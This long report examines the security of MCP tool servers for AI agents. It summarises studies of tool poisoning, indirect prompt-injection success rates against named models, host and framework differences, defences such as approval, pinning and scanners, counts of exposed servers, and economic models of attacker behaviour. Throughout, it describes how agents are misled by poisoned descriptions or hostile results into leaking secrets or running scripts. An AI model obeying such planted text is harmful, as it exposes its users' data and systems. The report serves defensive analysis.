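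A model that is better at reading tool descriptions is still exposed to gaps in the protocol itself. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) tested attacks on a related interface through which web pages offer tools to agents. Two attacks that exploited the protocol led agents running GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to call a malicious tool in 94% and 100% of trials on average. Attacks that relied on the wording of a description averaged between 0% and 59%.

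Fixed test cases also understate what a persistent attacker can do. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition whose participants wrote their own attacks. The attacks succeeded in 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 and in 8.5% of about 19,600 on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Yet participants got Opus 4.5 to carry out 13 of the 37 harmful behaviours at least once, and got Gemini to carry out all 37. If each attempt independently had a 0.5% chance of success, an attacker making 200 attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰). Real attempts are not independent, but a low success rate per attempt gives little protection against someone who can keep trying for free.

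### How much depends on the host

The same model can behave differently in different hosts. Zhao and colleagues built a malicious server for each of 12 attack types and tested most of them on Claude Desktop, the code editor Cursor and a simple host of their own, with five models and 15 runs per combination. Poisoned tool descriptions succeeded 89.3% of the time on average. GPT-4o resisted all of them in Cursor and none in the simple host. When the researchers gave the simple host Cursor's system prompt (its standing instructions to the model), the success rate fell from 100% to 6.7%.

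Attacks using hostile tool results succeeded every time, but they counted as successful if the model passed malicious content on to the user, which is a weaker standard than stealing a file. Several of the other attacks with a 100% success rate relied on malicious code in the server, so they show that hosts run whatever the user installs but little about how easily text misleads a model.

In *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared seven clients in November 2025. They tried four poisoned tools on each, meant to read private files, log the user's activity, create a deceptive link, and download and run a script. Of the 28 combinations, they rated 16 safe, 7 partly safe and 5 unsafe. Four of the unsafe results came from Cursor and one from the coding assistant Cline.

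The experiment by Huang and colleagues can't establish their claim that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model. Cursor ran on several models at its default setting, while Claude Desktop ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the model may explain part of the difference. Many of the safe results also came from the model's refusals. Cursor and Cline ran the downloaded script when the user explicitly told them to, which is weaker evidence of manipulation than running it unasked.

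Shaikh and Montaruli's results better separate the framework's effect from the model's, because every framework ran nearly the same set of models. Nine of their twelve configurations had attack success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. A framework that only passes descriptions to the model adds almost no protection on average. A finished application can add some through its system prompt, its dialogs and the actions it allows, but buyers can't assume that it does.

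### How well the defences work

User approval depends on what the user can see. Huang and colleagues found that Claude Desktop and Cline displayed every value the agent was about to send, but users had to scroll sideways to read long ones. An attacker can have the agent put a stolen password beyond the edge of the window. People who approve dozens of calls a day also stop reading them. The tests did not measure how often users notice an attack, so they give no success rate to compare with those of other defenses. Approval is probably most useful when requests are rare and specific, such as before an agent emails a new address or runs a command for the first time.

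With pinning, the client records a tool's definition and blocks any changed version until the user approves it. Signing lets the client check who published the definition and whether anyone has altered it, but a malicious publisher can also sign a definition. Huang and colleagues propose both but did not test them, and Shaikh and Montaruli found no framework that compares a description with the previous one. Pinning would stop rug pulls that change the description, and it takes little effort. It would not stop a tool that was malicious from the start, a remote server whose code changes behind the same description, or hostile text in results.

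Scanners look for suspicious text or code before the user runs a tool, but they miss many malicious servers. Zhao and colleagues generated 120 such servers, ten for each of 12 attack types. The scanner mcp-scan, which mainly examines tool descriptions, caught only four. All four were among the ten with poisoned descriptions, so it missed six of the servers it was best suited to catch. Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, which uses a language model to inspect code, caught all ten servers with malicious start-up code but only four with poisoned descriptions and two with hostile results.

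Shaikh and Montaruli built a simple pattern-matching scanner that rejected 20 of their 45 scenarios and 7.2% of 125 harmless descriptions. At that rate, a company with 500 legitimate tools would get about 36 false alarms. Attackers can also test their text against a public scanner before they publish it. Scanning is worth doing as an easy first filter, but a clean result is weak evidence that a tool is safe.

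The best evidence for separating permissions is accidental. In the framework AG2, only 4.6% of Shaikh and Montaruli's attacks succeeded, and nothing reached the decoy server. The models still issued the harmful calls, but AG2 rarely completed the outgoing ones. Shaikh and Montaruli warn against treating AG2 as secure, because a different set-up would let the calls through. Still, the result suggests that blocking outgoing calls works even after the model has been fooled. Another framework, Pydantic AI, refused to load two tools with the same name, which stopped 14 scenarios before the model saw them and helped lower the attack success rate to 16.6%.

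Separation limits what an agent can do, since many of the jobs people want from it involve sending something. One compromise is to split the work between two agents. The first has no access to secrets. It reads the outside text and passes only a fixed set of fields, such as a category and a priority, to the second, which does have access. If the first agent passes on free text instead, the attacker's instructions can reach the second, as they reached the coding agent through Seer.

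Better model training probably explains why the attack success rate in Shaikh and Montaruli's test fell from 14.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 1.9% for Claude Sonnet 5. Training also protects against malicious text from every source, including servers that aren't malicious themselves. But the provider controls the training, a company may switch to a cheaper model without noticing that it is less resistant, and the competition showed that determined people can still defeat the protection. For an agent with valuable access, the strongest protection combines a resistant model with narrow permissions, which limit the damage when the model fails.

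### Where protection is missing

Most security products concentrate on tool descriptions. Rostamzadeh and colleagues compared 49 attacks with 13 defences and asked which part of the system should stop each attack. Eleven of the 13 defences address tool poisoning. None addresses attacks on the host that divert the agent into a different series of actions (control-flow hijacking), and only one addresses interception of messages between client and server. The researchers found the most persistent gaps in the host, the network connection and the supply chain through which people obtain tools.

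The gap in the host matters most for misleading text because the host has access to both the user's request and the agent's next action, and can still block that action. The host is also where a rug pull becomes visible if the tool passed its review.

Even this assessment overstates the protection, because Rostamzadeh and colleagues judged coverage from each product's design and did not test how well it detects attacks. They count mcp-scan as covering tool poisoning, although it missed most of the poisoned descriptions in Zhao and colleagues' test.

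The gaps exist partly because no supplier has to fill them. Shaikh and Montaruli filed five reports about unchecked descriptions with four suppliers, who rejected all five. Framework developers can leave the problem to the model's provider, and providers can leave it to the application's developers. For now, whoever deploys the agent has to deal with it.

### What laboratory success rates leave out

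A laboratory success rate is the chance that an attack works once the agent has read the attacker's text, and doesn't include the chance that the agent reads it at all. Shaikh and Montaruli's experiment, like most tests of tool poisoning, starts with the malicious server already installed. An attack that works half the time has no victims if nobody installs the server, while one that works 0.5% of the time has 500 if 100,000 agents read the text. Hostile results reach agents more easily, since the attacker can post to a bug tracker or send an email without persuading anyone to install anything.

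Laboratory tests also tend to leave out the people who might notice an attack. Tenet, which has a commercial interest in the claim, says conventional security products miss agentjacking because every step is authorised. But the attack leaves a fake error in the victim's records and a malicious package in a public library, where one alert developer could expose the whole campaign. Resistant models make discovery more likely. In 530 tests, Claude Opus 4.8 explicitly refused 223 times, citing the poisoned description. In a real campaign, each refusal could have warned a user, so an attacker who targets many agents at once risks discovery through the ones that refuse.

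Finally, researchers in a laboratory can count a theft as successful once they obtain the secret, but a criminal still has to make money from it. A stolen cloud key may open a valuable system or an empty test account, and the owner may cancel it within hours. Other methods, such as ordinary phishing, may earn the attacker more for the same effort. A high success rate shows that an attack is possible, but whether criminals use it depends on how many agents it can reach and what those agents can access.

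## How many tool servers are exposed or flawed?

Published counts of MCP servers at risk range from a few dozen to 200,000, largely because they count different things. A registry (a public directory of servers) may list a server that nobody runs. A server may be reachable from the internet but have no flaw, or have a flaw that outsiders can't reach. Even a reachable, flawed server may hold nothing an attacker could sell or use. Researchers know least about how many servers attackers could profitably use, although that number matters most to attackers.

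### Servers listed in registries

The largest counts come from registries. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025) covers 67,057 entries collected from six registries in mid-2025. Several entries could point to the same project, 1,379 had dead links, and some projects offered no tools. The study's software could extract tools from only about 31,000 entries. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2025) found 8,401 valid projects across six marketplaces and classed more than half as low-value or abandoned.

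*ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues, 2026) tested how many listed servers would run, starting with 13,875 records in which one repository appeared 35 times. Removing duplicates, archived projects, client programs and projects with fewer than ten stars (GitHub's measure of popularity) left 2,222. Of these, 1,404 were in Python or JavaScript and offered at least one identifiable tool. Only 273 of those completed a tool call in the test environment. Many of the rest needed a password or an outside service, so they might work well for their owners, but a registry entry is weak evidence that a working server exists.

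MCP's official registry listed 21,643 servers in August 2026, according to Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*. The median server had one star.

### Changes behind an unchanged name

A registry entry is also an unreliable guide to what a user will get next month. Kraishan compared successive versions of the 8,900 servers that had published more than one. Of these, 51.1% had changed their description, software packages or web addresses, and 40.6% had made at least one of what Kraishan calls silent changes, in which the server's identifiers stayed the same but its meaning or destination changed.

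The 40.6% is less alarming than it sounds, because every edit to a description counts as silent, even a corrected typo. More worrying, 370 servers (4.2%) moved their remote address to a different host under the same registry name. Kraishan thinks most of these were routine migrations, but a takeover would look the same in the registry, and the protocol does not notify existing clients of the change. The registry also keeps no record of tool definitions, so these figures exclude any rug pull that changes only a tool's behavior or description.

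When a developer deletes or renames a GitHub account, anyone may be able to register the old name, while registries continue to link to it. Li and Gao found 212 entries whose owners had deleted their accounts and 304 whose owners had renamed them, all with old names that an attacker could register. These made up about 1% of the entries in the four registries they checked. They also found nine GitHub access tokens that developers had pasted into public setup examples, five of which still worked.

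Servers with silent changes had about three times the odds of a serious finding in Kraishan's code scan. The changes probably don't cause the flaws, but careless maintenance could explain both. If it does, frequent unexplained changes are a useful warning sign for someone who can't inspect the code.

### Servers reachable from the internet

Internet scans count servers that respond. *MCP Servers on the Internet*, by Censys, a company that scans the whole internet, reports 12,520 MCP services on 8,758 addresses on April 28, 2026. Censys asked each service what it offered but never ran a tool. By May 6 its count had passed 21,000, but Censys had started looking for MCP only on April 24, so much of this rise probably came from finding servers that were already there.

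Of the 12,520 services, 11,379 listed at least one tool to an unidentified caller, though some may still have required credentials to run it. Two other studies looked at authentication more closely. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found candidates through two search engines for internet-connected devices and confirmed 7,973 live servers. They checked 100 by hand and found one false positive. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) searched eleven sources, including package libraries and certificate records, in four scans during July 2026, then confirmed 640 servers and tested 414 by calling their tools.

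| | Zhou and colleagues | Padilla |
|---|---|---|
| No OAuth | 69.6% of 7,973 | 91.8% of 414 |
| No credential of any kind | 40.6% of 7,973 | 22.8% of 464 (one scan) |

Padilla's 91.8% is the share of servers without OAuth, which may still require a fixed key or token. In the one scan where Padilla counted servers that required no credential, they made up less than a quarter. The 91.8% also comes from a skewed sample, because Padilla dropped servers that rejected every probe. Padilla also writes that testing covered only servers with no authentication requirement, which would make a high figure almost inevitable. Zhou and colleagues' 40.6% is a better estimate of the share of reachable servers that let anyone in.

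Servers that use OAuth can still be insecure. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 OAuth servers they could log in to and found at least one flaw in the login process of every one. These were only about 5% of the OAuth servers they had found, and many of the rest were private company systems that denied them access, so the result may not apply to all OAuth servers.

Many servers also stay reachable only briefly. Of the 464 that Padilla confirmed on July 21, 193 (41.6%) no longer responded as MCP servers three days later. Padilla's likely explanations include temporary test deployments, restarts of free hosted services and laptops going offline, so some of the missing servers were probably only offline temporarily. Only 9 of the 41 servers that Padilla rated critical disappeared, perhaps because people were using them for real work. An attacker's list of targets therefore goes out of date within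 days, but the best targets may last longer.

### Two counts of 687

Censys and Padilla both report a figure of 687, but they counted different things. Censys counted services that appeared, based on pattern matching of their tool names, to offer control of a computer, such as running commands or managing processes. Padilla counted individual tools on the 640 confirmed servers that could run operating-system commands without authentication.

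Padilla cites Censys only for the total of 21,000 servers, and nothing in either work shows that the 687 was copied. The match may be a coincidence, but Padilla's figure is hard to reconcile with the rest of the study. If 22.8% of the 640 servers required no credential, about 146 servers would have to hold all 687 tools, or nearly five each, whereas Censys found an average of only 6.5 tools, data sources and prompts of every kind combined per service. Treating the two figures as confirming each other would be unwise until someone repeats the count.

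Censys's count of 687 is also imprecise, because a tool's name does not prove what the tool does. About 90 services had tools with names as explicit as "run_command" or "shell_exec". Some reachable servers are probably not real. Censys found what looked like many API keys, spread across 18 hosts, in the configuration data of one apparent production server, but judged it most likely a honeypot or a fabricated test.

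### Servers with a flaw

Publicly reported flaws give only a minimum count. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, searched CVE records and the repositories of 100 servers. Only 35 of 116 CVE entries directly concerned open-source MCP servers. Including the flaws they found in the repositories, they counted 53 vulnerabilities in 45 servers.

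Researchers who search for unreported flaws find far more. Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance*, ran general and MCP-specific checks on the code of open-source servers. Li and Gao, and separately Kraishan, matched code against patterns that often indicate a flaw. Ananto and colleagues ran the servers and sent them hostile input, a technique called fuzzing. Their program, ToFu, used each tool's description to infer what input the tool should accept, then looked for other input that it accepted, such as a file path outside the permitted folder.

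| Study | Sample | Servers with a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Hasan and colleagues | 1,899 open-source servers | 7.2% with general flaws, 5.5% with tool poisoning |
| Li and Gao | About 31,000 registry entries with readable tools | 2.7% (833) |
| Kraishan | 14,353 servers in the official registry | 7.6% with serious flaws, after correction |
| Ananto and colleagues | 273 servers that ran in the test environment | 43.2% (118) |

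The right denominator for the 833 vulnerable servers is the number of entries whose tools Li and Gao could read. People often use all 67,057 entries instead, which gives 1.2%. Even with the right denominator, a server listed in two registries may count twice.

The 43.2% includes MCP servers whose flaws would not let an attacker take them over. Ananto and colleagues started with 508 reported flaws and confirmed 253, after discarding 103 false alarms and 152 duplicates. In 115 cases, a tool returned hostile text without making it safe, which mainly matters if another program displays the text as a web page. Another 58 flaws let a caller forge log entries. The more dangerous kinds included 64 path errors, 7 flaws that let a caller direct the server's own network requests, and 3 command injections. The sample was unusual because it contained only servers that had at least ten stars and worked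 without special credentials.

Kraishan's study is the most careful about false alarms. Kraishan checked 42 findings of each type by hand and multiplied each raw rate by the share that proved real. Only 7 of the 42 command injection findings were real, so that rate fell from 1.06% of servers to 0.18%. The rate for all serious flaws fell from 11.1% to about 7.6%. Most of the remaining flaws were code that could leave a server open on a network, for example by turning authentication off. Hasan and colleagues counted general flaws instead, so the similarity between 7.6% and their 7.2% is probably a coincidence. One person did all the checking in Kraishan's study, and other reviewers might have judged some cases differently.

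Two methods can even flag a similar number of servers without flagging the same ones. On the same 273 servers, ToFu flagged 118 and a code review by the model Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 119, but only 71 servers were on both lists. Cisco's scanner flagged 46. Together, the six methods tested flagged 206 of the 273, or 75%. According to Ananto and colleagues, *Rethinking MCP Security* (Chen, An and colleagues, 2026) also found that results vary widely between scanners. A company that relies on one scanner will therefore miss many of the problems another would report, and a survey's flaw rate depends heavily on the scanner used.

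Estimates differ most for tool poisoning. Hasan and colleagues found it in 5.5% of servers, Padilla's software flagged it in 47 of 414, Li and Gao found 18 servers with suspicious descriptions, and Kraishan found none in 14,353. These differences probably come more from the detectors than from the servers. When Li and Gao read the descriptions they had flagged, most were demonstrations. Similarly, in VirusTotal's *What 17,845 GitHub Repos Taught Us About Malicious MCP Servers* (2025), an AI reviewer marked 1,408 projects as probably malicious, but hand checks found security researchers' demos and careless beginners' code among them.

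Blatant tool poisoning therefore seems to be very rare in public registries. The amount of hidden poisoning is unknown because Kraishan's patterns cannot detect disguised instructions.

Popularity and verification badges are poor guides to which servers are safe. Kraishan found almost no correlation between a server's stars and the number of findings in its code, although popular servers did somewhat better than others of the same size and age. TrendAI's *Stars Don’t Save You*, which covers 9,695 servers, reports that servers with a verification badge averaged nearly as many security issues as those without one.

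### The estimate of 200,000 vulnerable installations

In an April 2026 report on the stdio transport, OX Security estimated that up to 200,000 installations were vulnerable, about ten times the number of MCP services Censys could reach in early May. Censys counts servers that respond over a network, whereas OX was concerned with applications that start servers as local programs. Many of those never appear in a scan, so the lower Censys count does not refute OX's estimate.

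But for the same reason, the surveys above cannot support the estimate either. Counting software copies that contain the risky code would also overstate the danger, because only some applications let outsiders influence the command. OX's firmest number was its count of more than 915 exposed copies of Langflow. The 200,000 is best read as an upper limit on how many installations might contain the hazard, not as evidence that attackers could take over that many.

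### Pynt's 92%

Another widely repeated estimate comes from Yosef's *Quantifying Risk Exposure Across 281 MCPs*, which the security company Pynt published in July 2025. It put the share of high-risk set-ups at 9% with one server, 52% with three and 92% with ten. If each server carried an independent 9% risk, the share with ten would be only 61% (1 − 0.91¹⁰), so Pynt must have made a different assumption.

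Yosef did not disclose the formula, according to *MCP Poses Security Risks*, which lists the findings behind it. Of the servers studied, 13% accepted input from untrusted sources such as email or web pages, 72% had a sensitive power such as running code or reading files, and 9% had both and counted as high-risk. A simple assumption reproduces every published figure. Suppose a set of servers becomes high-risk as soon as both traits appear anywhere in it, even on different servers. Suppose also that the 13% and 72% leave out the servers with both traits, so that 6% have neither. The chance that a random set of *n* servers is high-risk is then:

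1 − 0.78ⁿ − 0.19ⁿ + 0.06ⁿ

Here 0.78ⁿ is the chance that no server takes untrusted input, and 0.19ⁿ is the chance that none has a sensitive power. The last term adds back the sets in which no server has either trait, which the formula would otherwise subtract twice.

| Servers | Pynt's figure | Independent 9% risks | Both traits in the set, 13% and 72% excluding the overlap | Both traits in the set, 13% and 72% including the overlap |
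|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 36% | 17% | 36% | 22% |
| 3 | 52% | 25% | 52% | 33% |
| 5 | 71% | 38% | 71% | 50% |
| 10 | 92% | 61% | 92% | 75% |

The match is too close to be chance, so Pynt very probably used this calculation, which may contain a mistake. Pynt (2025) reported that 72% of servers had "at least one sensitive capability", which would normally include servers that also take untrusted input. On that reading, the result for ten servers is 75%, as the last column shows.

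The risk does depend on the combination of servers, as Pynt says, but Pynt's result is only the chance that a random set of servers contains what an attack needs. It doesn't account for whether anyone attacks, whether the model follows the attacker's instructions or whether the host blocks the action. Pynt's announcement still called the 9% an "exploitation risk", and VentureBeat's headline, *MCP stacks have a 92% exploit probability*, made a stronger claim.

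People also don't choose servers at random. Someone who installs a mail reader and a file tool has both traits with two servers. A coding agent that can already run commands has both once it adds one server that takes untrusted input. For any particular set-up, listing which tools read outside text and which can do harm is easier and more accurate than relying on the average.

### Servers worth attacking

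No survey has counted the servers that an attacker could both get into and profit from. The best evidence comes from Zhou and colleagues, who looked at a random selection of the 3,233 servers that required no authentication. Most of those they examined were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. One let anyone who connected query more than 5,000 records in a company's customer database, which its owner had meant to keep internal. The records included names, email addresses, phone numbers and home or business addresses. Zhou and colleagues do not give the size of the selection, so the finding cannot be turned into a rate. If 1% of the open servers held similar data, that would be about 30 servers; 10% would be about 320.

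Censys's categories suggest a similar or somewhat larger number. In April 2026, besides services with command tools, it found 1,056 that appeared to offer direct database access, 145 that handled email or other notifications, and 9 that processed payments. Censys did not test whether real databases or accounts lay behind them. Together, these figures suggest that hundreds or low thousands of internet-facing servers are worth an attacker's effort, far fewer than the registries list. The estimate is rough, and it would rise if attackers valued test servers just for their computing power.

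It also leaves out local servers, which internet scans cannot detect and may well be the majority. Attackers reach these servers through malicious packages or planted text, so one popular server can pose more risk than thousands of abandoned ones.

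## When does a new interface repay a purpose-built exploit?

Before a purpose-built exploit earns anything, someone has to spend time or money studying the interface, writing the attack and testing it. Mass attackers, who seek many victims of modest value, will do this only if they expect to earn enough to justify the effort. An attacker who wants one company's secrets may be content with an exploit that works once.

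A mass attacker makes a profit when

*N* × *s* × *v* > *C*

where *N* is the number of servers the attacker can reach, *s* is the share of attacks that succeed, *v* is the profit from each victim, and *C* is the cost of developing the exploit.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attacker can reach 10,000 servers and succeeds against 2% of them, or 200 victims. The exploit costs $20,000. If each victim brings in $30, the attacker has $6,000 in revenue and a net loss of $14,000. At $200 each, the revenue is $40,000 and the net profit is $20,000. The attacker breaks even at $100 per victim.

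Even a profitable exploit may not be worth writing, because the attacker could have spent the same weeks on something else. If an old, reliable method would have earned $25,000 in that time, the new exploit is a poor choice even at $200 per victim. Attackers can therefore ignore an insecure, profitable interface as long as their existing work pays better. A new interface can also become attractive when an old target gets harder to attack or exploits get cheaper to write. In the example, an exploit that cost less than $6,000 would be profitable even at $30 per victim.

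### Why most possible attacks never happen

*Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) applies the same condition to the internet as a whole. Averaged over all attacks, including those that fail, an attacker's gain must exceed the cost, which includes finding suitable victims and turning access into money.

Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, was trying to explain why most of some two billion internet users ignored most security advice yet escaped regular harm. Even two million criminals would have 1,000 users each to deal with, so very few users can ever face an attacker determined to try everything. Florêncio and Herley's *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of a bank account that opens to anyone who knows the name of the owner's dog. The trick works on an occasional account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information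 is worth.

The most important factor is how an attack's cost grows with the number of victims. Herley calls an attack scalable if doubling the number of targets adds very little to the cost, as with phishing emails and self-spreading worms. The gains then grow faster than the costs, so, as Herley said in Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, "you attack everyone as often as possible." But an attack on millions of people is easy to notice, so it alerts defenders and shows rival criminals what works.

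Most techniques don't scale because they need some effort for each victim, so the attacker has to choose targets well. Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* argues that this works only when value is concentrated in a few victims and is visible from outside. Suppose one target in 10,000 is worth attacking, and the attacker needs one attack in 20 to pay. The attacker must then find an outward sign that is about 500 times as common among worthwhile targets as among the rest (0.05 ÷ 0.0001). For comparison, by Herley's figures, a mammogram gives a positive result only about 14.5 times as often in women with cancer as in women without it. Herley's *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012) also found that as worthwhile victims become rarer, the share of them that an attacker can profitably pursue falls sharply.

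Access is also worth less than people tend to assume. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so a thief with a stolen password needs an accomplice to pass the money on before the bank notices, and each accomplice can make only one or two transfers. A botnet (a network of hijacked computers) that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned its owners $2.7 million. Criminals could buy access to infected computers for $100 to $180 per thousand. At the top price of 18 cents each, the $20,000 exploit would need about 111,000 victims to break even. Those prices are old, but they show that an exploit for a few thousand tool servers can break even only if a server is worth dozens of times as much as an ordinary home computer was.

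### O'Donnell's model of Mac malware

For many years, criminals wrote a lot of malware for Windows and almost none for Macs. O'Donnell (2008), in *When Malware Attacks (Anything but Windows)*, used a simple model to predict when this would change. The paper is the best-known attempt to estimate how popular a new target must become before attackers turn to it.

The model has two platforms. The rival (the Mac) has a share *f* of all computers and the dominant platform (Windows) has the rest, 1 − *f*. Antivirus software on the dominant platform stops a fraction *d* of attacks, and the rival's users have no antivirus. Every computer is worth the same to the attacker. An attack on the dominant platform therefore succeeds on (1 − *d*)(1 − *f*) of all computers, and an attack on the rival succeeds on *f* of them. The rival becomes the better target when

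*f* ≥ (1 − *d*)(1 − *f*)

which rearranges to

*f* ≥ (1 − *d*) / (2 − *d*)

| Attacks that antivirus stops on the dominant platform (*d*) | Share at which the rival becomes the better target |
|---|---|
| 80% | 16.7% |
| 88% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 9.1% |
| 93% | 6.5% |
| 95% | 4.8% |

O'Donnell assumed that antivirus stopped 80% of attacks, which gives a threshold of one computer in six. If Macs made up a smaller share than that, attackers would rationally leave them alone even though they had no antivirus. The table also shows that a platform can become a target without changing, because better defences on the dominant platform send attackers elsewhere.

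The first serious test came in April 2012, when malware called Flashback infected around 700,000 Macs. Macs then made up about 11% of computers, according to *Musing* (2012) in ;login:, a magazine for computing professionals, so the outbreak came well before they reached the predicted 16.7%. The model fits an 11% share only if Windows antivirus was stopping about 88% of attacks. Slashdot's *Game Theory, Antivirus Improvements Explain Rise In Mac Malware* reports a similar explanation from O'Donnell, who thought the original estimate of antivirus quality had been too low and that newer detection rates put the threshold at 6.5%.

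This defense of the model is not very convincing. If the threshold was 6.5%, attackers were late, because Macs already made up 7.4% of computer sales in early 2009, according to an estimate from the research firm Gartner cited in TUAW's *Malware, Macs, and crying wolf*. Antivirus may have improved between 2009 and 2012, which would explain the delay, but someone would need to have measured the improvement at the time. Raising the detection rate from 80% to 95% lowers the threshold from 16.7% to 4.8%, so someone can fit the model to almost any outbreak in that range afterwards. A commenter on Slashdot made this objection in 2012, and a writer for SecurityBrief UK had already called the one-sixth figure arbitrary. The reported numbers also don't always match the formula. Computerwoche's *Mac malware goes from game to serious* reports O'Donnell's threshold as about 6% for a detection rate of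 90%, but the formula gives 9.1%.

The Mac's share is also hard to measure. TUAW compares Gartner's sales figure for late 2010, 9.7%, with a count of visits to popular websites in February 2011, which gave 11.7% to 17.6% in the United States, Canada and several European countries. Macs were far below O'Donnell's original threshold by sales, but had reached it in some countries by website visits.

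Over the longer record, attacks on Macs grew gradually, without the sudden switch that the model implies. In autumn 2010 the security company Sophos was seeing one or two attacks a week on Macs and tens of thousands a day on Windows (Fortune, *Is Mac under a virus attack*, 2011). In May 2011 Krebs on Security (2011) reported that a criminal was selling a kit for building Mac malware, which the seller called the first of its kind. Flashback followed a year later. By October 2015 Macs had nearly 17% of the market, and researchers had found 948 new samples of Mac malware that year, compared with 180 in the previous five years combined (MacDailyNews, *As Apple's Mac market share surges, hackers take aim at OS X*, 2015). But more than half of the new samples only displayed advertisements. In 2021 Apple's head of software, Craig Federighi, said that the amount of malware on the Mac was unacceptable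 (Slashdot, *Craig Federighi Says the Mac Has An 'Unacceptable' Malware Problem*). He was defending the iPhone's closed app store in court at the time, so Apple had a reason to stress the Mac's problems.

Growth was probably gradual because attackers are not all alike. Thousands of criminals competed for the same Windows users, so a newcomer with the right skills could do well on a smaller platform that nobody else was attacking. The model leaves this out because it compares the two platforms as if one attacker had to choose between them. The differences among attackers suggest that the first attacks on a new interface should come before its share reaches any calculated threshold, and that these attacks are weak evidence of when most attackers will follow.

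The formula finds the share at which both platforms bring in equal revenue, but it leaves out the cost of moving from one to the other, which also delays attackers. Scientific American's *Big Mac Attack* reports that criminals could buy Windows malware on an established black market for hundreds or thousands of dollars, while there was no real market in Mac malware or the tools to write it. Anyone who wanted to attack Macs had to build the tools first. A kit like the one on sale in 2011 matters because every buyer can use one developer's work.

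The security company F-Secure raised the more basic objection that market share is only one part of the attacker's calculation. An earlier wave of Mac malware had spread through Google's image search, where criminals had pushed their own pages up the results. F-Secure argued that the incentive came from Macs' 15% share multiplied by this easy route to their users, and that the wave would collapse once Google fixed its search results. Flashback fits this argument well. It spread through a Java flaw that Apple had not yet fixed in its own version, although other versions had received a patch in January 2012. The number of Macs hardly changed that spring, but attackers now had a way to reach many of them at once. In the break-even formula, the route determines *N*, because an attacker gains nothing from a platform's users without a way to reach them.

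O'Donnell also took each platform's share as fixed. In *Malware and Market Share*, Arce (2016) lets users move to the safer platform and finds that the ratio of the two platforms' shares settles at the square root of the inverse ratio of their vulnerabilities. To keep four-fifths of the market, a platform would have to be one-sixteenth as vulnerable as its rival. So far, this model seems to describe tool protocols poorly. Developers choose MCP because most AI applications support it, and there is little sign that they leave when researchers find flaws.

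### Why attackers keep using old exploits

While O'Donnell models which platform to attack, Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, ask how long an attacker who already has a working exploit will wait before building another. They call the attacker work-averse because writing a new exploit takes effort, and the attacker has no reason to make that effort while the old one still brings in enough.

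In their model, an exploit loses value as owners patch their machines. An old exploit that once worked on a fraction θ_old of *N* machines works on only *N*θ_old*e*^(−λ*t*) of them after time *t*, where λ is the rate of patching. A new exploit costs *C* to develop and raises the fraction of machines the attacker can reach to θ_new. Each machine brings in revenue *r*, and δ measures how much less the attacker values money that comes later. The best time to introduce the new exploit, which is equation 6 in the paper, is

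*T** = (1/δ) × log[*C*/*r* − (δ/(λ + δ)) × (θ_new − θ_old) × *N*]

The first term in the brackets, *C*/*r*, is the number of victims needed to pay for the exploit. The second is the number of machines that only the new exploit can reach, reduced to allow for patching and delayed earnings. The more the first exceeds the second, the longer the attacker waits.

| If this rises | The wait for a new exploit becomes |
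|---|---|
| Cost of the new exploit (*C*) | Longer |
| Revenue from each machine (*r*) | Shorter |
| Machines that only the new exploit can reach | Shorter |
| Machines that the old exploit can already reach | Longer |
| Rate of patching (λ) | Longer in the equation, though probably shorter in practice |

An attacker who already has an exploit for one flaw in a software version reaches no new machines by adding an exploit for a second flaw in that version. Allodi and colleagues therefore expect mass attackers to use only one exploit per software version, to prefer flaws that are easy to exploit, and to replace their exploits slowly.

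The effect of patching is less clear than equation 6 suggests. Fast patching shortens the life of a new exploit, which makes it less worth building. The equation includes only this effect. But fast patching also shortens the life of the old exploit, which should push the attacker to replace it. *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (Allodi and Massacci, 2015), an earlier version of the work, predicted that this second effect would be stronger.

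Equation 6 is useful for predicting such directions but not dates. It gives a wait of about 36 years for the invented $20,000 exploit, assuming 200 newly reachable victims worth $30 each, an annual discount rate of 20% and owners who patch 90% of machines within six months. Nobody could measure an attacker's costs, revenues and patience well enough to get a believable date from it.

### What the Symantec data show

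To test the model, Allodi and colleagues used records from more than a million computers running Symantec security software. They checked whether successive attacks on the same machine used the same flaw. They could not observe when attackers wrote their exploits, so they used the time between the two attacks as a proxy.

Attackers kept using old exploits for years. The next attack on a machine was more likely to use the same flaw than a different one until about 800 days after the first attack. After 1,000 days, the same exploits still accounted for about 20% of attacks. The effects of a flaw's low complexity and of the greater control it gave over a machine also matched the model's predictions.

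The 800 days measure how slowly attackers as a group replaced exploits for software they were already attacking, not how long a new product can expect to be left alone. A single criminal could have attacked such a product on its first day without affecting the figure much.

Attackers used two exploits against the same version of Internet Explorer, which should be rare under the model. But the code for the two was almost identical, so the second took almost no extra work, and this apparent exception supports the model.

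Against server software, attackers used new flaws in the same version about as often as flaws in a different version, and sometimes more often, though that difference may have been due to chance. Allodi and Massacci had expected something like this because companies often protect servers with firewalls and other defences, and an attacker may need several exploits to get past them. The 2015 version of the study also found that new exploits arrived sooner for servers.

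| Software | Median wait between the first exploit and one for a different flaw |
|---|---|
| Servers | 117 days |
| Internet Explorer | 214 days |
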